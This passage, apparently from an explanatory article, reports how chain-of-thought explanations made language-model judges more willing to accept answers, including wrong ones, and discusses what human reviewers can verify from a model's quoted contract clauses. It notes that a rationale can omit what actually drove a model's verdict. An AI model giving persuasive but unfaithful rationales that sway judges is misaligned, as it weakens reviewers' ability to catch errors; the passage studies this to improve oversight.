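The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw an explanation. To separate a greater willingness to accept from a better ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

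discrimination = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(right answers rejected)]

Here *z* converts a percentage to a position on the standard bell curve, and a lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. With a chain of thought, judges rejected an average of 28.6% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 11.7% of right ones, down from 23.3%. For these averages, the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.88 while discrimination barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.63, so the judges mostly became easier to convince.

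The same calculation for the students who saw highlighted reasoning gives a similar shift in criterion, from −0.11 to −0.45. Their discrimination also fell, from 1.39 to 1.14. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the calculation uses group averages.

The effect isn't universal, since two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations. Telling judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. These effects varied by model, and the conservative instruction slightly backfired for one, so it's worth testing either instruction on the judge you plan to use.

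### What a reviewer can verify

In the contract example, a quotation of clause 7 lets a reviewer check some parts of the verdict "contradicted" but not others.

| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Does clause 7 exist in these words? | The quotation and a text search, which a program can do |
| What does clause 7 allow? | The full clause, and any definitions it uses |
| Does clause 7, taken alone, contradict "All copies must be destroyed"? | The clause and the hypothesis |
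| Does another clause override clause 7? | The whole contract, including schedules and amendments |
| Did clause 7 lead the model to its verdict? | Tests that change the input, since a rationale can omit what influenced the label |

Suppose the model wrongly answers "entailed" and quotes clause 6. The quotation passes the first check, and a reviewer who reads only those words will probably accept the verdict. If the interface opens the contract at clause 6, the reviewer can also see the exception in clause 7. This is a good reason to show quotations in place rather than copy them into a separate box.

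Showing the surrounding text won't help if the exception is thirty pages later. Searching for "clause 6" would find an exception that names the clause, but not one in a separate letter or one that refers only to "any duty to return or destroy materials". The model could also search for passages that count against its verdict, as Kambhamettu and colleagues' interface does for research claims. That would give the reviewer more to check, but a model that missed the exception once might miss it again.

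Someone has to read the whole contract to rule out an override. This may take less work per verdict when a firm checks many hypotheses against the same document. ContractNLI has 17 hypotheses per contract, so a reviewer with the full list at hand could check all 17 verdicts in one careful reading. For a large collection, the firm could do this for a random sample of contracts and estimate how often the quoted clauses leave out an exception.
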